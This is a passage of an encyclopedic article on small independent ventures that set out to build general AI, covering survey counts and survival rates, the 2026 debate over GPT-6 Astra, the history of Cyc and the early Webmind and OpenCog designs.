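# The track record of small independent ventures that set out to build general AI

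## Which ventures count, how many there have been, and why their record matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Most AI is narrower. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do almost nothing except play chess. Since the 1980s, a number of small companies, nonprofits and single founders have announced that they would build AGI directly, without the staff or money of a large technology company. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, began in 1984 and is one of the oldest. Most of these ventures have had modest results. The main exception is DeepMind, which started as a small London company, joined Google in 2014 and became one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

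The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the whole of human intelligence, but by about 2000 people also used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. In 2001 a group of researchers who wanted to return to the original aim were planning a book and could not agree on a title. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both founded ventures, also took part in the discussion. Around 2005 the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out that he had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, which the group had never seen.

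Definitions of AGI still differ in what they measure. According to Huxiu, OpenAI defines it by economic value, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic by how far AI speeds up research, and the AI researcher François Chollet by efficiency in learning. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper of October 2025, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and borrows its list of abilities from the theory behind human intelligence tests. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates breadth from level of performance, which these definitions tend to mix. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic but has no breadth, while the first large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. Breadth is what matters for the ventures, because they promised it and other AI companies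 of their time mostly did not attempt it.

### Independent AGI ventures

An organisation counts as an independent AGI venture if it meets three criteria. It must state general AI as its direct goal, which excludes firms that sell narrower software and hope for something general in the long run. It must not be part of a large technology company or a state programme. It must also have had roughly a hundred staff or fewer for most of its existence, a somewhat arbitrary limit that excludes organisations with the resources of a major laboratory.

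Some well-known efforts fail these tests. The AI research groups at Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu have been part of very large companies. The Human Brain Project, a consortium that hoped to simulate the brain, relied on European Union funding. OpenAI began as an independent nonprofit but has been too large for most of its existence. Soar at the University of Michigan and ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, two long-running designs for a whole mind in software, are academic research projects. DeepMind counts for the years before Google bought it. Government contracts do not disqualify a company. Cycorp, the Texas firm behind Cyc, counts because it remained a private business while doing work for US defence agencies.

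The record of these ventures matters because some researchers fear that an individual or a small group could build AGI that causes a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) write that the first project to succeed may be a small, underfunded group that gets lucky. The independent ventures have actually tried to build AGI, so how far they got is some of the only direct evidence of whether a small group could do it. The reason each one stopped is also evidence, because a single good idea can fix a mistaken theory, while fixing a shortage of chips takes a great deal of money.

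### Terms from machine learning

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it gets from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a small transformation and passes the result to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Large networks have billions of parameters.

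Training sets the values of the parameters; no programmer chooses them. Each round of training runs an example through the network, measures the gap between the actual and desired output, calculates which small change to each parameter would narrow the gap, and makes all of those changes. After enough rounds, the network also gives good answers on examples that were not in the training data.

Compute is the amount of computation, and therefore of chips and electricity, needed to train or run a system. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processing units, chips that carry out many calculations at once, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a few organisations, the frontier laboratories, can pay for training on that scale. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

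A large language model is a very large neural network that learns, from an enormous amount of text, to predict the next word in a passage. To do this well, a network needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser points out, so people can use the model for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

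A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, is ARC Prize's set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation first had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human standard is the median number of moves that successful players needed. A high score is evidence about similar tasks, but how much it implies about other tasks is usually open to argument.

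### How many projects there have been

The best counts come from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 72, in 37 countries. Both surveys cover every kind of AGI project, including those at universities and large companies, so only some of the projects they count are independent ventures.

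Both surveys also rely entirely on public material, such as scholarly papers, project websites, press articles and the proceedings of AGI conferences. The 2020 survey adds searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It records seven attributes of each project: the type of institution, access to the source code, links to the military, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Many of these entries are judgements, and the survey warns that other researchers could read the same websites differently.

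The count rose from 45 projects to 72 mostly because of better searching, and the field itself hardly grew. Looking back with their wider methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify 70 projects that had been active in 2017.

Companies had 45 of the 72 projects, the largest share. Of these, 39 belonged at least partly to private companies and 6 to publicly traded ones. Universities had 15. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although the authors suspect that many more had it. Excluding the 23 projects at universities, governments and publicly traded companies leaves 49, or 48 without OpenAI, which was already too big to count. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the known AGI projects in 2020 were small independent efforts, many of them obscure.

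They were also very small. The size classes that Fitzgerald and colleagues used depend mainly on full-time staff, with some allowance for funding, publications and outside collaborators:

| Size class | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects in 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 | AGI Laboratory, AIXI |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 23 | AGi3 (Peter Voss's company), AIBrain |
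| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 | Graphen, Sanctuary AI |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 | Microsoft Research AI, Vicarious |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | Blue Brain, DeepMind, Human Brain Project, OpenAI |

Nearly three quarters of the projects (53 of 72) fell into the two lowest classes. Some were one person's part-time hobby, while the largest had teams of over 100. Some of the projects were also related. For example, Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used technology from OpenCog.

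Fitzgerald and colleagues could establish a position on safety for only 34 of 72 projects. Of those 34, 18 had some dedicated effort to make AGI safe, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The silence of the other 38 is weak evidence of neglect, since a team can work on safety without announcing it, but many did not think the subject worth discussing publicly. Purely corporate projects did a little better than purely academic ones, with 19 of 42 at least acknowledging the issue, compared with 5 of 13.

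Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of 39 further projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. Most were small companies whose Crunchbase or GitHub profiles contained words like "AGI" or "superintelligence". A few may have been doing real work in private. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that others may have used the terms to attract attention, for instance from search engines. Together with the 72 active projects, this makes 111 that claimed to be working on AGI. About a third of them showed little or no sign of doing so, which makes an announcement alone poor evidence that a project is under way.

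### How long projects last

Of the 70 projects that were active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020. If projects disappear at a steady rate, the yearly loss follows from the cube root of the share that survived three years:

57 ÷ 70 = 0.814, or 81% over three years

0.814^(1/3) = 0.934, or a loss of about 6.6% a year

At that pace, half of any group of projects would be gone after about ten years. That survival rate is surprisingly high for tiny organisations with a very distant goal, and it is probably an overestimate.

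One reason is that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any visible sign of life between 2018 and 2020, even a new blog post or a change to its website. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted. The updates did not need to show progress toward AGI, so the figure measures whether someone was still maintaining the project and is weak evidence of whether the work was progressing.

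The other reason is how Fitzgerald and colleagues assembled the 2017 group. Baum had found 45 of the 70 projects at the time, and 33 of those (73%) were still active three years later. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified the other 25 in hindsight, and 24 of them were still active. Searching in 2020 for projects that existed in 2017 favours the ones that lasted. Six of the 25 had no public presence until after 2017, so they could enter the data only by surviving. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had missed many dead projects, because profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online. Still, the 45 projects that Baum listed in advance are a better sample for measuring survival. Their record implies a loss of nearly 10% a year, at which rate half would be gone in about seven years.

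Even this is better evidence about universities than about start-ups. Of the 12 projects that dropped out of Baum's list, eight were at universities and one was at a state laboratory, and several of these ended when the leader retired or took another job. Only three were companies, and one of them, the Canadian firm Maluuba, ended because Microsoft bought it.

### What the surveys could have missed

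The count of 72 projects is a minimum. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, so they were more likely to miss Chinese, Russian and Japanese projects. They also could not see secret work by armed forces or by companies that had not yet announced their plans. They guessed that about six projects were hidden in 2020, because six had stayed out of sight in 2017.

Small projects are the easiest to overlook. Of the 39 projects that were new in the second survey, 37 fell into the two smallest size classes, and 26 were found only because that survey used new sources. A third survey with more sources would very likely have found more one-person efforts, but probably not another project the size of DeepMind.

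A more serious gap is that the surveys left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such teams to examine one by one, and researchers disagreed about whether the technique could lead to general intelligence. Since then, large language models, which are built with deep learning, have become the most general AI systems in existence. The surveys therefore miss some of the most relevant work under way in 2020, which was being done by people who did not use the word AGI. The counts also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and drew a great deal of money and many new companies into the field.

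Most importantly, the surveys record the size of the projects but not their capability. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered capability more important than size and said their method could not measure it. Judging capability requires a closer look at individual cases.

### Three yardsticks

Three questions apply to every venture. Did it achieve its stated aim of building general AI? Did anyone outside it use a program, method, dataset or idea that it produced? Did the organisation continue, close or move into a different business, or was it sold?

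One question would not be enough, because a venture can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A company may fail to build AGI but still sell for a large sum, or it may run out of money after publishing work that others build on for years. Long survival proves little by itself, because a patient owner can keep a project alive without results, as the loose meaning of "active" in the surveys shows. Adoption by outsiders is harder to fake because it requires people with no stake in the venture to find its work useful.

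### The claim of September 2026

Whether a venture built general AI depends on what counts as general AI, which became a public dispute in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as AGI and that he believed the company had reached it, but he left users to decide (Axios). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train the model, declared outright that AGI had arrived (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

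One of the first detailed responses came from the AGI Society, a nonprofit that promotes research on general AI and has close ties to the small ventures. AGI Society's *Governance* lists Goertzel, who founded several of those ventures, as chair of the society's first board in 2011. AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* still lists him as chair, with Pei Wang as his deputy. They were hardly neutral judges, since they had spent decades on their own designs, most of them quite unlike a large language model, but they also knew the history of the question better than almost anyone.

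The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It therefore compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Others require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, or a machine to hold ordinary human jobs. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

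The Society concluded that Astra's results provide evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had yet tested the model directly on others. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but the company said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and checked it.

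Others were more definite. ARC Prize reported a nearly perfect score for Astra in one of its two test set-ups but declined to call the model AGI, because the test's puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another director of the Society, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued as early as 2023 that existing language models were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

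This disagreement over definitions matters less for the small ventures than one might expect. The definitions range from ones that the language models of 2023 meet to ones that would require something beyond Astra. A system that handles far fewer kinds of task than a 2023 chatbot is not general AI under any of them.

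## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

Cyc is a program that reasons with common-sense facts and rules, nearly all of them written by hand. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the project in July 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. Cyc is probably the longest and most expensive attempt to reach general intelligence through symbolic AI, which works with explicit statements that people can read.

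Lenat came to the idea after two of his earlier programs had stopped learning. He wrote the first, AM, for his Stanford doctorate in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached the natural numbers and the primes, then stopped finding worthwhile concepts. Lenat thought this was because AM could not invent new rules of thumb, so he gave that ability to its successor, EURISKO. He used EURISKO to help him win a space-battle game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. But every morning he had to delete its bad ideas and add some good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. He concluded that people keep having new ideas because they have a huge stock of everyday knowledge, and that a program would need the same knowledge to keep learning.

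The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, funded Cyc for about ten years. MCC was a research consortium that American technology companies had set up in response to Japan's programme to build intelligent computers. As the consortium wound down in 1995, Lenat moved the project into a new private company, Cycorp.

### The knowledge pump

Lenat compared his plan to priming a water pump. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to read ordinary English, it would learn the rest of what people had written with less and less help. After catching up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments. The plan therefore depended on getting Cyc to the point where it could learn by reading instead of by manual entry.

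The first published plan, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work. The team soon decided it should instead encode what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

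To find such knowledge, the staff took ordinary sentences and asked what a reader must know to understand them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. If "roof" replaces "head", they know the wet roof is the barn's. An employee would note that horses have heads, then generalize this as far as it remained normally true, for example to animals having heads.

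General rules saved the team a lot of work. Cyc needs the fact that no moose is a mouse, and a similar fact for every other pair of species. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, writing a rule for each pair would take 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, rules. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and wrote one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

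### How Cyc answers a question

Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as an assertion in CycL, a formal language that Cycorp developed. "Dogs are mammals", for instance, is roughly `(genls Dog Mammal)`, where `genls` links a category to a broader one. CycL can also express hopes, beliefs and statements about other statements. Most systems of this kind use simpler languages because computers can reason with them faster, but Lenat thought a general AI had to be able to represent anything people say to each other.

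Every assertion belongs to a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. Assertions in different microtheories can contradict each other without causing trouble. When asked to name some Jedi, Cyc gives several names in the *Star Wars* context, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. Microtheories also reduce repetition, because assertions in the context for 2023 don't each have to state the year.

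Most assertions are only true by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and compares them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc has an argument for each language. It chooses Basque because the argument about Vitoria is more specific.

Lenat and Marcus work through a longer example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description says who is watching, who is walking and that she has never walked before. Six everyday rules lead from there to the answer:

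1. A daughter is one of her parent's children, so the girl is this person's child.
2. People love their children, so the parent loves her.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so she has accomplished something significant.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the parent knows about it.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
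6. Happy people smile, so the parent is smiling.

In logical notation, the second rule is:

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, every person loves each of their children. A program cannot determine in advance which rules to combine. The standard method is to assume the opposite of the answer, here that the parent is not smiling, and to keep combining pairs of statements until two contradict each other. The assumption must then be false. The steps to the contradiction also explain the answer, and Cyc can print them in stilted but readable English.

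Because the rules have exceptions, the result is a strong argument but not a proof. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time and the exceptions were independent, the conclusion would hold about 74% of the time (0.95^6 = 0.735). Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. Many of those steps, such as arithmetic, have no exceptions, but if all hundred were only 99% reliable, the conclusion would hold about 37% of the time.

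The greater difficulty was speed, because a general method that can handle any CycL statement takes far too long when there are millions of assertions to combine. Cycorp therefore wrote specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. One stores chains of location in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked experts what short cuts they used and often wrote another reasoner.

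The general reasoning method stayed in Cyc as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out more than a million times in a row. They switched it off in about 2010, and Cyc ran slightly faster. Although the project aimed at general intelligence, people had supplied most of Cyc's useful reasoning methods one at a time, much as they had supplied its facts.

### What it cost and who paid

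Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a project of about 50 people over four decades, or 2,000 person-years, which produced tens of millions of assertions. *Cyc*, a history published in April 2025 by the Berkeley computer scientist Yuxi Liu, gives totals of 30 million assertions and $200 million. Dividing $200 million by 2,000 person-years gives $100,000 per person-year, so nearly all the money must have gone on staff. A larger budget might not have helped much. Cycorp tried bigger teams and found that they usually got less done in total, because their work was less consistent and their management chains were longer.

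After MCC, about half of Cycorp's revenue came from the US government, mostly from military and intelligence agencies, and the rest came from companies. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, of which the military had paid $25 million. In 2003 a Pentagon surveillance programme, Total Information Awareness, provided $9.8 million. Lenat admitted in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding advanced the work he wanted to do. Liu believes that companies have been the only source of money since 2016. Cycorp said that it was profitable, free of debt and almost entirely owned by its employees.

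### Lenat's predictions

Lenat often gave dates for when Cyc would begin to learn by itself. Liu collected these from decades of papers, talks and interviews:

| Date of prediction | Prediction | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc will know enough by 1995 to start learning on its own | In 1995 it had 1 million assertions, which staff had entered by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc will learn by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 it could gather sentences semi-automatically, but only about half were correct |
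| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine will exist by 2020 or 2025 | In 2021 Cyc had over 25 million assertions and still did not learn by itself |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc will have 100 million assertions by 2007 and know all that humanity knows by 2011 | In 2015 it had about 15 million assertions |

In 1991, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 10 million facts before its learning sped up. Cyc passed that number years ago and now has roughly three times as many assertions, but that never happened. The size of the task therefore probably doesn't fully explain Cyc's slow progress.

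If Cyc's existing knowledge made new knowledge much easier to acquire, the cost of adding assertions should have collapsed. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 per assertion before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. That could be a sign that existing knowledge helped, but most industries become more efficient with practice, and the later assertions were probably easier to write because they formalised business rules that clients already had on paper.

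In 2016 Lenat announced that Cyc was essentially done. He told MIT Technology Review that most of the missing knowledge belonged to specialised fields such as finance and oncology (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). Seven years later, he and Marcus wrote that people still checked each new assertion by hand.

### Project Halo and the commercial work

Cyc rarely faced tests designed by outsiders. The best documented was Project Halo, which Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, launched in 2002 as a step toward a program that could tutor students in science. According to *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, by UT-Austin's Knowledge Systems Group, three teams had four months to build a knowledge base from 70 pages of a textbook. It had to do well on an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, a first-year university-level test for American school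 students. The teams were Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by the research institute SRI International.

The systems answered between 30% and 50% of the exam questions correctly, about as well as the median human candidate. Graders rarely found errors in Cyc's explanations but marked it down for burying the important chemistry under trivial steps. According to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, the work cost about $10,000 per page of textbook, which would come to $7 million for a 700-page book.

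This was a respectable result in 2002 for a small part of one subject, but it was much less encouraging for Lenat's larger idea. Cycorp started with about 14,000 existing concepts and Ontoprise started from scratch, yet the earlier work gave Cycorp no obvious advantage. However, Vulcan had chosen those 70 pages partly because they were fairly self-contained, so common sense was of little use.

Cyc also had paying clients. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and that a leaked document suggested the National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats. MIT Technology Review describes another case, in which Cyc flagged possible insider trading after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc had a rule that people who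 sit together know each other.

The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used Cyc to answer doctors' questions about heart patients. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc needed for the project were already in its knowledge base. If he was right, this is the strongest evidence that general knowledge carried over to new work, but the figure is Cycorp's own. Users still typed their questions in restricted English and picked the right interpretation from a list. Liu found no commercial project that clearly required Cyc to understand free text or clearly did better than ordinary business software would have.

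Some former employees doubted that Cyc relied much on common sense. In online discussions that Liu quotes, they say programmers often wrote special code to produce answers that Lenat expected Cyc to reason out for itself, and didn't tell him. These accounts are anonymous and Liu treats them as rumour, but they fit what Lenat and Marcus say openly about the 1,100 reasoners.

### Why Cyc never learned to read

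Cyc failed at the reading step. By about 2000 it could turn CycL into English, but the reverse is much harder because English sentences are full of ambiguities. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for animals, and a program has to choose the right meaning before it can write the correct assertion. Lenat expected Cyc's common sense to resolve these ambiguities, but it never did so reliably enough for Cyc to read unsupervised. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's grasp of language was often not good enough and was well behind ChatGPT's.

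Critics also say that hand-written knowledge is brittle: it fails suddenly when something is missing. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it down. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. An employee can fix any one such gap in minutes, but nobody can list them all in advance.

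Cycorp's secrecy made it hard to tell how serious these problems were. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. OpenCyc, a partial version that Cycorp released in 2001 and withdrew in 2017, had no major outside use. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that its closed design may be why. The closed design may explain why few researchers adopted Cyc, but even Cycorp's own staff, who had full access, could not get it to learn by itself.

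### The case for pairing Cyc with language models

Lenat's last defence of the project was his 2023 paper with Marcus. They argued that language models produce plausible but often wrong text, and that a system like Cyc could make them more reliable. It could check a model's claims and supply a chain of reasons for the correct ones. It could also generate training data made up of millions of obvious truths that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. A language model, in turn, could translate English into CycL, removing the obstacle that had held Cyc back.

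These were proposals, and the paper reports no tests of a combined system, though it does include one attempt at translation. Lenat's team asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day in 2022. The result looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc might be able to repair such mistakes, and that this would still be easier than translating from scratch.

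Lenat had argued for decades that a program could not understand language without a large store of common sense, and that no program could learn common sense from scratch. He saw training neural networks on raw text as an attempt to avoid the work of building that store. Yet, as Liu points out, he now hoped that such a network would do the translation that Cyc, with its tens of millions of assertions, could not. Lenat could still maintain that the networks lacked real understanding and needed Cyc to check them, but the premise behind four decades of manual entry, that hand-entered knowledge had to come before reading, looks wrong. Cases like this one are part of the evidence for the broader argument that general learning methods with enough compute beat built-in knowledge. Later ventures such as OpenCog combined logic with learning from the start.

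### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after finishing the paper. He had shortened it from an unfinished draft that, as Marcus recalls in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, ran to nearly 40,000 words and discussed why Cyc had worked when it did and failed when it did. Marcus concluded that Lenat had "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way, and PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* passed that verdict on to researchers in the field.

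Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses in 2025, after its founder's death. Liu wrote to ask who now led the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had tried Cyc on public benchmarks, but got no reply. People outside Cycorp still support the idea of a shared store of common sense. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new general-purpose one. Its 32 authors include Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, who both used to work on Cyc.

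## Webmind, OpenCog and SingularityNET: many methods in one shared memory

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, has been trying to build general AI since the 1990s through a series of companies and open-source projects. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), written with Bogdanov and colleagues, he recalls that writing down by hand everything a mind has to know seemed absurd to him. He wanted a program that learns, but he doubted that any single method of learning or reasoning would be enough. He therefore planned to combine several methods, such as logic and simulated evolution, in one program with a shared memory, so that one could help when another got stuck. He has kept this basic plan through several changes of organisation and software.

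### Webmind

Goertzel and five co-founders got their first money, enough for a few months, in early 1998 from the family of co-founder Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. According to *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), the company nearly went bankrupt several times over the next three years. Wealthy readers of a Wall Street Journal column about Webmind sent money, and a friend lent it more. In 1999 a small Chicago venture capital firm invested. One of its partners recommended Webmind to other investors as a topic for cocktail parties, since they would either get very rich or have been part of an interesting swindle. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, also invested that year and became chief executive.

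At one point Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil, and about 45 people worked on general AI. Their program, the Webmind AI Engine, consisted of many small agents that looked for patterns in data and in each other. Some agents found loose associations between ideas, some reasoned about those associations, and others bred new concepts from old ones. The team also tried to have the program learn language only from patterns in text. This worked poorly, so they added databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. Large language models later succeeded in learning language from patterns in text, using far more text and compute than Webmind had.

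In early 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the parts. It had millions of nodes and billions of links, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it. Its hundreds of settings affected one another, and it ran too slowly to make the experiments needed to find good values practical. Goertzel still considered the thinking machine three-quarters finished.

Webmind sold a few products that used parts of this work, including software that sorted documents by topic, but revenue stayed small. After the dot-com crash, an overseas media company withdrew from a planned investment of several million dollars, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The company had planned to finish the AI Engine in mid-2002 and expected it to show human-level intelligence. The investment would have kept the company going for a while, but the program was nowhere near ready for the test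 that mattered, whether it could learn from a teacher.

### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel and several colleagues continued at Novamente, a company he founded in 2001 to pay for the research through consulting. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) puts its staff at more than 20 and lists clients such as the defence company Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Very few of the staff worked on general AI. Goertzel (2007) describes that work as a spare-time project that had only just gained three full-time staff. Clients paid for fairly simple text analysis and pattern-finding, and none wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself.

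He estimated in 2007 that the team had built about 40% of the design. In 2010 he gave the same figure and explained that the needs of consulting projects had largely determined which parts the team built. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that consulting kept the team together without bringing the design much closer to completion.

Novamente demonstrated its program in simulated worlds. In one, the program controlled a humanoid figure, and a person controlling a second figure could teach it to play fetch or test whether it remembered a hidden object. Novamente also developed virtual pets that learned from their owners, and The Escapist reports that the company hoped to move on to talking parrots and babies.

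In 2008 Novamente released large parts of its software as an open-source project called OpenCog. Funding came in small amounts from several places. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI work, even though Yudkowsky had once given a talk at Webmind urging the company to stop. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between people and organisations, a Hong Kong government grant paid for six programmers in 2013–14 to adapt OpenCog for toy robots. OpenCog also lists side projects in finance and genomics. Like the toy robots, these were practical uses of the software that did not require general intelligence.

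### The shared memory

The design centres on the Atomspace, a network that holds everything the program knows. Its nodes stand for things and concepts, such as "dog" or "mammal", and its links record how they are related. Goertzel calls both nodes and links Atoms. A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links, so the network can represent a belief about a belief. If one link means that dogs bite, another can connect that link to Anna to record that she believes it.

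The Atomspace resembles Cyc's store of assertions, but it also holds programs, goals and the results of learning, and each Atom can carry numbers such as a probability. All the methods read from and write to this network, so a pattern that one method finds in data can immediately become a premise for another's reasoning.

The main reasoning method, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), gives each statement two numbers. Strength is an estimate of how often the statement is true, and confidence reflects how much evidence that estimate is based on. Suppose the program has observed 90 poodles, 81 of which were pets. The strength of "poodles are pets" is 81/90, or 0.9. A common formula for confidence is n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant that the designers choose. If k is 10, the confidence is 90/100, also 0.9.

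The program has also observed 40 pets, 32 of them friendly, so "pets are friendly" has a strength of 0.8 and a confidence of 40/50, or 0.8. To work out how likely a poodle is to be friendly, it also has to allow for poodles that aren't pets. Suppose 20% of all animals are pets and 30% of all animals are friendly. Friendly pets then make up 16% of animals (0.2 × 0.8), which leaves 14% that are friendly but not pets. Since 80% of animals aren't pets, the chance that one of these is friendly is 0.14/0.8, or 0.175. The program can now combine the two cases:

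0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.7375

With A for poodles, B for pets and C for friendly animals, the general rule is:

s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

The conclusion also needs a confidence. One simple approach is to take the lowest confidence among the premises, here 0.8, which is worth 40 observations. If the program then sees how 30 poodles behave and 27 are friendly, it has a second estimate, with a strength of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.75. It can average the two by their amounts of evidence, provided that the evidence doesn't overlap:

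(40 × 0.7375 + 30 × 0.9) / 70 = 0.807

The new confidence is 70/80, or 0.875. This method is more flexible than Cyc's weighing of arguments, because new evidence changes a conclusion gradually. But the first calculation assumes that pet poodles are as friendly as other pets. If they aren't, the answer is wrong, and the confidence value doesn't reflect the error.

PLN also has Cyc's speed problem. A large Atomspace allows an enormous number of inferences, nearly all of them useless, and PLN alone has no good way to choose among them.

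### Cognitive synergy

Two other methods are supposed to help with this. One of them, Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), treats attention as a kind of money. It gives some to Atoms that have recently been useful, passes part of it along their links and charges them for staying in memory. The other methods then concentrate on the Atoms that hold the most.

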